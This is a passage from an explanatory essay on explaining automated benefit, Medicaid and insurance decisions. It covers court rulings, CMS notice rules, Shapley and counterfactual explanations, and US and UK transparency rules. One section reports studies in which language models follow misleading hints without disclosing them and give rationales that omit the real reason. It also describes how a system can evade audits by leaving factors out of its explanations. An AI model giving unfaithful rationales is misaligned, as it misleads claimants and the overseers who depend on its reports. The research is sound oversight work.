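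The ruling had little lasting effect. The department proposed an emergency rule allowing the algorithm, and a legislative body approved it the same week. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees both programmes, told Arkansas that it could not return to nurses' discretion, which a CMS official called subjective (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned an order holding the department in contempt. Requiring public notice gives people a chance to object to a method before the state uses it, but a state that fails to give proper notice can correct this by repeating the procedure. Each recipient still needs to be told the reason for each cut to her own benefits.

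### Tennessee's termination notices

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In March 2019 it introduced software to determine who qualifies. Medicaid has dozens of eligibility categories, so a person who no longer fits one may still fit another.

TennCare told people in letters ending their coverage that it had considered every category, rule and fact, so those who believed the letters had no reason to ask whether a category had been missed. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found after a trial that this statement was misleading. Programming errors and design defects had kept the software from consistently checking all the categories, including some for people with disabilities.

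The letters also cited a 95-page set of regulations to support the decision, a practice the court held violated both the Medicaid Act and due process. They also left out two ways to keep or regain coverage. People could show good cause for failing to meet TennCare's demands, or have their eligibility reconsidered if they sent missing documents within 90 days of losing coverage.

The court found that the plaintiffs had not proved one of their claims, that each letter should explain why the person failed to qualify under every other category. A letter explaining dozens of categories could easily have made the relevant one hard to find. After the ruling, the two sides were to enter mediation, and the judge postponed deciding on an injunction, according to Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules*.

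### Notices under the Medicaid work requirements

States will soon send many more notices that depend on matched records. CMS projects that the new Medicaid work requirements will reduce enrollment by about 2.3 million people in fiscal year 2027, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. CMS can exempt a state from them until December 2028 at the latest.

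Under CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), a state that cannot confirm that someone has met the community engagement requirement must send her a "notice of noncompliance" and give her 30 days to show that she has met it or that it does not apply to her. The notice must explain which months count, what would prove compliance or an exemption, how and by when to send the proof, what happens if she does not respond, and how to apply again.

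The state does not have to say in the notice which records it checked or what it found in them. Suppose the warehouse worker from the earlier example has to show that she worked 80 hours in December, but the state's wage data end in September. She learns from the notice that she must prove her hours, but not that the state has no December wages for her, so she may wonder whether her employer reported the wrong figure. A state could add one sentence: "Our latest wage record for you is from September."

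If she does not satisfy the state, the final notice must list her failure to make a satisfactory showing as a reason. That may be enough for someone who never replied, but someone who sent three pay stubs needs to know whether the state found them illegible, counted too few hours or never received them. The rule does not prevent a state from adding this explanation, and the Idaho rulings suggest that due process would require it.

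The rule addresses one of Tennessee's failures by requiring states to consider all other grounds for eligibility before they deny or end coverage. It also keeps the reconsideration period for people who lose coverage because they did not send information. However, its list of what goes in the first notice covers reapplying but not reconsideration. States should explain reconsideration in the notice that ends coverage, since a Tennessee judge has already found it unlawful to leave that out.

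### Specific reasons for prior authorization denials

Since 1 January 2026, many health insurers have had to give a "specific reason" when they deny prior authorization, according to CMS. The requirement covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, and it applies regardless of how the provider sent the request, TechTarget reports. The American Society of Hematology notes that it doesn't cover drugs, traditional Medicare or other commercial insurance. In 2026 CMS proposed further rules on prior authorization for drugs.

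CMS chose not to define "specific reason". Its examples include a reference to the plan provision behind the denial and a citation to the coverage criteria, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024). A citation helps a surgeon's office that knows the criteria and has the patient's record, but a patient who gets only a section number is in much the same position as the Tennesseans with 95 pages of regulations.

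The insurer must give this reason to the provider, but separate rules govern the letter to the patient, so a surgeon may know which criterion the request failed when the patient does not. An insurer may also respond to a request by asking for more information, which can avoid some denials (CMS, *Prior Authorization API*). If only an operation note is missing, asking for it is better than denying the request, even with a good explanation.

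### The right to an explanation in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The customer, known in the case as CK, tried to use the right the GDPR gives people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

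The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case, C-203/22, in February 2025. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also allow her to understand and challenge the decision.

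A complex formula or a description of every step in the computation is not an adequate explanation, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person who receives it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at her address for two years instead of three months. She could then check whether the lender had her address history right.

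A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. The person may still never see the information under this procedure, whereas the judge in Idaho wanted participants themselves to be able to use the protected material.

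The affected person has to invoke this right, and it clearly applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22. If a caseworker meaningfully reviews a fraud score before suspending a benefit, the agency may owe the claimant much less.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. When an organization bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the decision, the affected person can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

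Article 86 would cover the caseworker's fraud score, but probably not a private insurer's claims software or a fixed set of rules, since neither clearly counts as a high-risk system. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 until the Act's delayed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

### Rewriting a denial letter

Suppose the therapy patient's insurance is a Medicaid plan, and it sends her this invented letter on 15 April:

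> We have reviewed your request for 14 physical therapy sessions. Based on all available information, we have approved your request in part. The remaining sessions do not meet our medical necessity criteria. A licensed clinician reviewed this decision. You have the right to appeal. Please see your member handbook.

The patient cannot tell from this letter how many sessions she may have, which criterion she failed or what the plan concluded about her knee. The phrase "all available information" is also misleading, as it was in Tennessee, because the physician relied mainly on a summary that left out the therapist's warning. The letter does not mention the software that wrote the summary or give the deadline to appeal, which she has to look up in a handbook.

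The plan could replace it with the following:

| Item | Rewritten letter |
|---|---|
| Decision | We will pay for 10 of the 14 sessions your surgeon requested. We will not pay for the last four. |
| Facts used | You had knee surgery on 2 March. On 6 April your therapist recorded that you could walk without a stick. We found no record of any falls since your operation. |
| Rule applied | Our guideline allows 10 sessions after this operation. It allows more if a patient has fallen or cannot exercise safely at home. We enclose the page. |
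| Role of the software | A computer program summarized your medical record and recommended 10 sessions. |
| Who reviewed it | Dr. Lena Ortiz, a rehabilitation physician, made the decision. She read the summary, your surgeon's request and the therapist's note of 6 April. She did not read the rest of your record. |
| What would change the result | A note from your doctor or therapist about a fall, or about another reason you cannot exercise safely at home, could qualify you for more sessions. |
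| How to appeal | Call or write to us at the number or address below by 14 June. If waiting could seriously harm your health, ask for a decision within 72 hours. You can have a free copy of your file. |

The patient can find the mistake in the sentence about falls. A list of only what the physician found would have omitted that sentence, so the letter also has to include what the physician looked for and did not find. The plan should take these facts from the physician's own written reasons. If software wrote a plausible justification from the file afterwards, the patient might use her appeal to answer a point that did not affect the decision.

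The statement about software goes beyond the American duty to give a specific reason, but it helps the patient's doctor, who can compare the summary with the full record. A plan that is reluctant to admit its physician did not read the full record can have her read the rest before she decides. If naming reviewers puts them at risk, the plan can give their qualifications instead.

Insurers may also worry that doctors who know the guideline will write whatever it requires. Some might, but the plan can check a note about a fall against the rest of the record, and keeping the criterion secret would also hurt patients who really do fall.

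The concern is more serious for fraud scores, because a dishonest claimant could use the exact weights and cut-off to avoid detection. An agency can withhold those numbers and still disclose the facts behind the score. It could write: "You reported $1,200 in wages for October. Your employer reported $1,900." The claimant could then produce a pay stub or explain that her employer had included a payment from September. To write such a letter, the agency has to know which facts raised the score, and the methods for computing this can identify the wrong facts.

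## Producing an explanation that matches how the system decided

When a system uses fixed rules or simple points, agency staff can see directly which facts raised a claimant's score. A complex predictive model needs a second calculation to identify those facts, and different calculations can give different main reasons for the same decision. A language model will write a fluent reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason affected the result.

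### Rules and points scores

For a rules-based system, the explanation is a trace that lists the rules the system applied, the data each rule used and the result. A trace might show that the software took a monthly income of $2,100 from a September wage record, compared it with a limit of $1,900 and refused the claim. The claimant can then check the income, the month and the limit.

The trace has to cover every rule that blocks the claim. Software that stops at the first failed rule saves a little computing time but leaves out any others. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Under federal rules, either fact alone bars admission. A language model that had the rules and the application cited only the assets when it explained the refusal. That explanation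 was true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused a second time because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. When separate sets of facts each justify a denial, the explanation must include at least one changeable fact from every set. To see how often this matters, Arunkumar V turned the SNAP rules for a one-person household into a program and ran every combination of circumstances through it. Of the 3,108 combinations that led to a denial, 2,176 had two or more independent reasons, and in 95% of those, citing any single reason was not enough for a recourse-valid explanation. These figures count combinations, not people, so the share of real applicants in this position could be quite different.

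In 45% of the denials with several reasons, facts the applicant could not reasonably change were enough to block the claim. Suggesting changes to these applicants wastes their time. Their letters should instead say that only correcting a mistake in their record could change the result.

A points score is nearly as easy to explain. Suppose a claimant needs 20 points for help at home and receives 6 for bathing, 5 for dressing and 4 for cooking. If the letter lists every item, she can see that the assessor gave her nothing for walking. Because the points are added together, correcting that item raises her total by the same amount whatever her other answers were. If it is worth 6 points, her total rises from 15 to 21, which is enough to qualify. As in Idaho, though, she cannot tell from the list why the state chose those weights.

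### Shapley values

In many predictive models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so it can't be assigned a fixed number of points. For example, a hypothetical eligibility score might have two inputs: *s*, the claimant's savings in thousands of dollars, and *m*, the number of monthly pay statements missing from her file.

score = 2*s* + *m* + (*s* × *m*)

The agency refuses any claim that scores 20 or more. The last term is an interaction, because a missing statement adds more to the score of a claimant who has savings. Our claimant has $6,000 and two missing statements, so she scores 12 + 2 + 12 = 26 and the agency refuses her. A real model would have many more inputs and no formula this short, but staff could still run it on altered versions of her file to get scores like these:

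| | No statements missing | Two statements missing |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | 0 | 2 |
| $6,000 in savings | 12 | 26 |

How many of the 26 points come from her savings depends on the order in which the factors are added. Starting from a claimant with no savings and a complete file, adding the savings first raises the score from 0 to 12. Adding them after the missing statements raises it from 2 to 26, a gain of 24. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. The savings get (12 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18 points. The missing statements add 2 points if they come first and 14 if they come second, so they get 8. The two values add up to her score of 26.

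For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of inputs is *n*, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and all the others have the values of some comparison case. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the score when the inputs in S already have the claimant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

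Just twenty inputs give more than a million combinations. SHAP, the best-known software for these calculations, therefore samples the possible orders of the inputs and approximates the result, as *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) describes.

The choice of comparison case can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose the agency compares our claimant with an approved one who has $5,000 in savings, a complete file and a score of 10. The 16 points between them now divide into 3 for savings and 13 for the missing statements. Her file and score have not changed, but the main reason for the refusal has switched from her savings to her missing statements. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the usual choice of comparison data as arbitrary. An agency that reports Shapley values should at least state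 whom it compared the claimant with.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result. If our claimant sends in one of the two missing pay statements, her score falls to 12 + 1 + 6 = 19 and the agency approves her claim. To get the same result through her savings alone, she would have to bring them below $4,500.

The first set of Shapley values therefore highlights her savings, which account for 18 of the 26 points, while the counterfactual identifies a single pay statement. A claimant who saw only the Shapley values might spend more than $1,500 that she needed, even though she already had the statement at home.

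In other cases the input with the largest Shapley value has no effect on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model with three inputs whose Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The total score is 22, and the system acts on any score of 1 or more. Removing the input whose value is 10 leaves a score of 2, so the decision stays the same. The decision changes only if both of the other inputs are removed.

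Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that would change the decision if all of them changed, with no smaller subset that would do the same. There can be several such sets, and somebody has to decide which is "smallest", since there is no natural scale for comparing dollars with documents. They suggest scoring each input by how hard it is to change, with an infinite score for anything the person cannot change. Otherwise, a system might explain a man's heart warning by telling him that he would not have received it if he were a woman.

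A benefits agency also has to distinguish facts that the claimant can correct from circumstances that she would have to change. It can usefully ask her to send her October pay statement, but it would be strange for the agency to advise her to earn $200 less, even if the arithmetic is right. If she earns too much, the agency should tell her so in the letter and let her check the figure.

Shapley values are still useful to the agency's staff, who may want to see whether one input dominates across thousands of scores. A single counterfactual cannot show this because it does not rank the inputs, as *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes. For the letter, the counterfactual is usually the better choice, and it is close to what the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian credit case.

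### Turning the numbers into sentences

A claimant can do little with a figure such as "savings: +18", so organizations have begun to use language models to turn such figures into letters. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this step separately. The researchers took 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, identified the three inputs with the largest Shapley values, and had five language models write the explanations. For each case they made one version that disclosed a characteristic such as sex or age, one that withheld it, and one that swapped it for another value. The predictive model did not use these characteristics.

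The letters still differed between groups in all four datasets. In some letters, certain values in the file triggered plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. Disclosing a characteristic also led the language models to explain less, or write in a more negative tone, for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Using a more faithful language model removed the problem of false statements, and withholding the characteristic removed most of the differences in explanation and tone, so an agency would need to do both.

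*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) proposes three checks that software can run on every generated letter. Each factor in the letter must be one that the calculation supplied, the letter must correctly state whether the factor raised or lowered the score, and the most important factor should appear. These checks are easy to run and would catch an invented reason, but they would miss a letter that told our claimant only about her savings, because savings were in the calculation, raised her score and had the largest value.

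### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the result. A reader cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since a false reason can sound more sensible than the true one. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the result, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not.

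The basic test of an explanation is to change one fact, run the system again and compare both the decision and the explanation with the originals. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report." If adding the word "secretly" reverses a model's judgment of Jordan, the new explanation should mention the secrecy. An insurer could do the same by adding a fall to a patient's record. If the recommendation rises from 10 therapy sessions to 14, an explanation that doesn't mention the fall is incomplete.

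But changing one fact at a time can mislead the tester. The housing family had two reasons for refusal, each enough on its own, so removing the excess assets would leave the decision unchanged, and a careless tester would conclude that the assets had played no part. The tester also has to change facts in combination.

Language models add another difficulty because harmless changes in wording can change their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives the example of adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt, which can make a model less accurate, and argues that existing tests do not account for this. A tester can reduce the problem by running the original file several times with trivial rewordings. If the decision changes in 8% of those runs, a similar rate after changing a fact is weak evidence that the fact affected the decision.

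An auditor who checks only the factors that explanations mention will never find one that they leave out, such as a claimant's nationality. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines audits with a limited budget and finds that when only mentioned factors are checked, rewards for accurate reporting do not guarantee honest explanations, because a system can avoid a check by omitting the factor. Using a small part of the budget to check factors chosen independently of the explanation removes the incentive to omit any.

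None of these tests observes the computation directly. Their results vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. A vendor that reports its explanations are "95% faithful" should therefore have to say which facts it changed and how it scored the answers.

### Why a language model's rationale may omit the real reason

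When a language model recommends 10 therapy sessions and gives three reasons, it generates the reasons the same way it generates any other text. The reasons may match what determined the number, but the process doesn't guarantee that they do. Researchers test whether they match by introducing an influence whose effect they can measure.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models released in 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". GPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and those of the other two almost never did. A claims file can contain similar hints, such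 as a note that an earlier reviewer refused the same request.

In the same experiment, each model had to quote the parts of the question that its reasoning relied on. Removing one quoted part changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the result with hints, because a question may contain several facts that each point to the right diagnosis, so removing one might not change the answer.

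Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but users often see only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the answer in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, a share that ranged from 20% to 95% across models. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. An insurer that keeps only the final answer would therefore lose much of the evidence of what influenced a decision, although keeping the reasoning would not recover all of it. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which reasoning models disclosed some types of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

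These percentages are rough because Young searched for keywords, and a word like "source" can appear for other reasons. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two ways of classifying models' reasoning gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical facts in questions put to AI models. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a small model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer. Keeping the same answer was often acceptable, since two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed. The failure was that the reasoning didn't reflect the new fact. Most of the models behind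 the 72.9% figure were small, so it is weak evidence about the best current ones.

There is also evidence in favor of such rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients with suspected heart disease who differed in one or two facts, and 18 models. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

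(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to carry some information about how the model decides. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

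Evidence is mixed on whether better models will explain their decisions more accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edit to a text would change their answer, and found that each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that did change it. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

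Describing a decision that fixed rules have already made is an easier task. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on it, including several released in 2026. When more than one rule could block the request, the strongest models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while the weakest did so 23% of the time. Even models that reasoned before answering did worse as the number of reasons for denial grew. With four or more independent reasons, six of nine tests of these models fell below 80%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial helped all the open models that had room to improve.

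Arunkumar V also found that the usual quality check, using a second language model to judge whether the stated reasons were correct, missed this failure and approved nearly every explanation. A strong model detected the problem when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An agency can test this more reliably by making the suggested change in a copy of the file and running the rules again.

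It is safest to have the rules or scoring model produce both the decision and the full list of reasons for it, and to use the language model only to put that list into plain words. If a language model makes the recommendation itself, no such list exists. A physician can use the model's rationale to decide where to look in the record, but she cannot treat it as an account of why the number was 10.

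### Interpretable models, validation or explanation afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations should use models that people can read directly, such as a short points score, rather than explain complex models separately. If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, Rudin reasons, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it can't tell whether hers is one of them.

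Readable models may be less accurate than black boxes, so the two have to be compared on each task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try to build a readable model, and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that simpler models sometimes perform worse, but cite a stroke prediction model that was as readable as an ordinary clinical score and matched the most accurate alternatives. Readable models are probably easiest to build from inputs such as income, age and household size, and hardest to build when the input is a scan or 200 pages of notes.

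Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues object to explanations of individual predictions on different grounds. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, current methods can help in studying how a model behaves overall, but a clinician who sees the explanation for one patient can judge only by intuition whether it makes sense. If a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, she may assume that the model responded to the kidney's shape, when it may have responded to something else in the same place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which such maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease.

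In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that qualified experts test a system against established knowledge and real outcomes and certify its performance. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing how. Babic and Cohen also argue, in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, that current explanation methods often fail to meet the conditions that would justify requiring them by law.

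*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's computation. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and patients rely on them anyway. If an explanation helps a doctor predict how a different blood test result would change the output, she understands something about how the system behaves. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with highlighted images, though the evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is mixed.

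A plausible explanation may not give the actual reason for a decision. A manager might reject a proposal by citing the budget when he is worried about his own job. The budget may be a good reason, but finding more money will not change his mind. This matters for benefits and insurance because a claimant who receives such an explanation may fix the stated problem and still be denied.

Recent reviews do not give the defenders enough support. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that no study it covered had fully tested explanations from SHAP or similar methods with clinicians. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, adds that a factor's contribution to a model's output does not show that treating that factor would help the patient. Experiments by Mayne and colleagues do support the defenders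 by showing that imperfect explanations can contain real information. But an error rate of 5% to 15% is hard to accept in a letter that someone relies on to keep her food benefits.

For eligibility decisions, Rudin's position seems the strongest. The law already sets out who qualifies, so a system that applies those criteria openly loses little, and the record of its steps gives the actual reason for the decision. Validation cannot replace that reason, because knowing that a system is right 97% of the time does not help a claimant discover that her own case was decided wrongly after her employer's wage report listed the wrong month. Relying on validation is easier to justify in image reading, where even a specialist may be unable to put into words what she saw, and a later scan or biopsy can show whether the model was right. Medical necessity decisions fall between the two, because the insurer's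 criteria are written down but the evidence is scattered through clinical notes. An insurer can use a language model to find the passages relevant to each criterion, and then apply the criteria in a form that the patient's doctor can read and check.

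## Showing the system to clinicians, regulators and the public

A doctor who reads an insurer's criteria can find a mistake in her own patient's case. She needs system disclosure to learn whether the software overlooks falls in one record out of 20, or does so more often when a therapist wrote the notes in Spanish, because a single case can't show her either pattern.

A hospital considering a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs to know how the developer tested it and on whom. Suppose the system detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 100 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are right, and nurses may soon learn to ignore them.

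Regulators need figures they can compare between insurers, and access to the files behind those figures. The public first needs to know that a system exists. Few claimants will read a technical record, but journalists and legal aid organizations do, and they can notice patterns that no single claimant could see.

### Labels for predictive tools in hospital software

In 2024, 99% of American hospitals kept their records in federally certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Since January 2025, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required the developers of this software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) compares these attributes to a label. The attributes include who built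 and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performed in validation and what its known risks are. The rule also required developers to manage those risks.

In December 2025 ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, proposed to abolish the labels as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolishes the labels and ends the duties to provide source attributes and manage risks. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

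ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination rules. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) breaks this down as $108 million a year. Hospitals may see little of the savings, because ONC assumes that developers will invest them rather than lower their prices.

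If clinicians don't read the labels, that is a good reason to stop displaying them at the bedside, but a much weaker reason for developers to stop writing them. ONC could have dropped the display and kept the labels. Some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that choose software and monitor its safety. Those teams could use a label to question a vendor before buying a tool, and later to compare the vendor's promises with the results.

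From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next set of rules, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of the year.

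### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA normally regulates software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, but Congress made an exception in 2016 for some decision support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exception's four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information about the patient or with sources such as clinical guidelines. It must make recommendations to a health professional, and it must let the professional "independently review the basis" for each one, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

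According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet this last condition by stating the intended use, the patient population and the inputs the software needs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review adds that developers should explain the limitations and show the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation. With that information, a doctor could see, for example, that software recommending an antibiotic had not accounted for the patient's kidney disease.

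A clinician also needs time to review what the software discloses. Under the January guidance, software for time-critical decisions may fail the condition however much it discloses. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time-critical". In one of its examples, the FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but does intend to oversee the same software if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

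The FDA leaves some software unregulated because clinicians can examine how it works. Software can pass this test even if no clinician ever does so, because the test covers only what the developer makes possible. This fits badly with HTI-5, in which ONC abolished a label on the ground that clinicians do not read such things. If ONC is right, the FDA's exception relies on a review that seldom happens.

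Nonalgorithmic argues that the discrimination rule is now the only federal protection for many tools outside device regulation. This is a little overstated, because a developer who wants to stay outside device regulation must still give clinicians the basis for the tool's recommendations. But the guidance is not binding, and developers usually judge for themselves whether their products qualify. An insurer's claims software does not face this requirement, because Congress also excluded administrative functions such as claims processing from device regulation.

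### The duty not to discriminate through patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* describes a 2024 regulation that applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Covered hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

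The definition is unusually broad. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* lists paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that determine eligibility for care or analyze medical necessity. An insurer therefore can't avoid the definition by replacing a machine-learning model with a fixed list of rules.

The duty to examine decision tools, set out in section 92.210 of the 2024 regulation, has applied since 1 May 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation because they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology reported before the May deadline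 that the health department had taken down several online compliance guides and was going through a major reorganization.

The regulation doesn't require a hospital to tell patients which tools it uses or what it found when it examined them. It also assumes that the hospital can learn what goes into a tool. HTI-5 makes the duty harder to carry out by removing vendors' labels, an obvious place to find that information.

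### Public registers in Britain and the United States

British government departments describe their algorithmic tools in public records that follow a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record starts with a short summary for general readers, then gives details of the data, the model, the risks and the part staff play. Since 2024, departments have had to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public.

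Departments were slow to publish the required records. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025. The requirement is government policy rather than law, so a department that publishes nothing faces no penalty. Local councils, which decide who gets social care, may publish records but don't have to. Departments can also leave out sensitive information, and the Department for Work and Pensions has kept details of its fraud models secret.

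The template also provides too little information to establish whether human review is real. It has fields for how staff use the tool and how people can appeal, but not for how often staff reject the tool's output or how many appeals succeed. A department can therefore fill in every field truthfully even if its caseworkers approve everything the tool recommends.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used to decide access to important federal benefits is high-impact. As under the EU's AI Act, adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system from this category.

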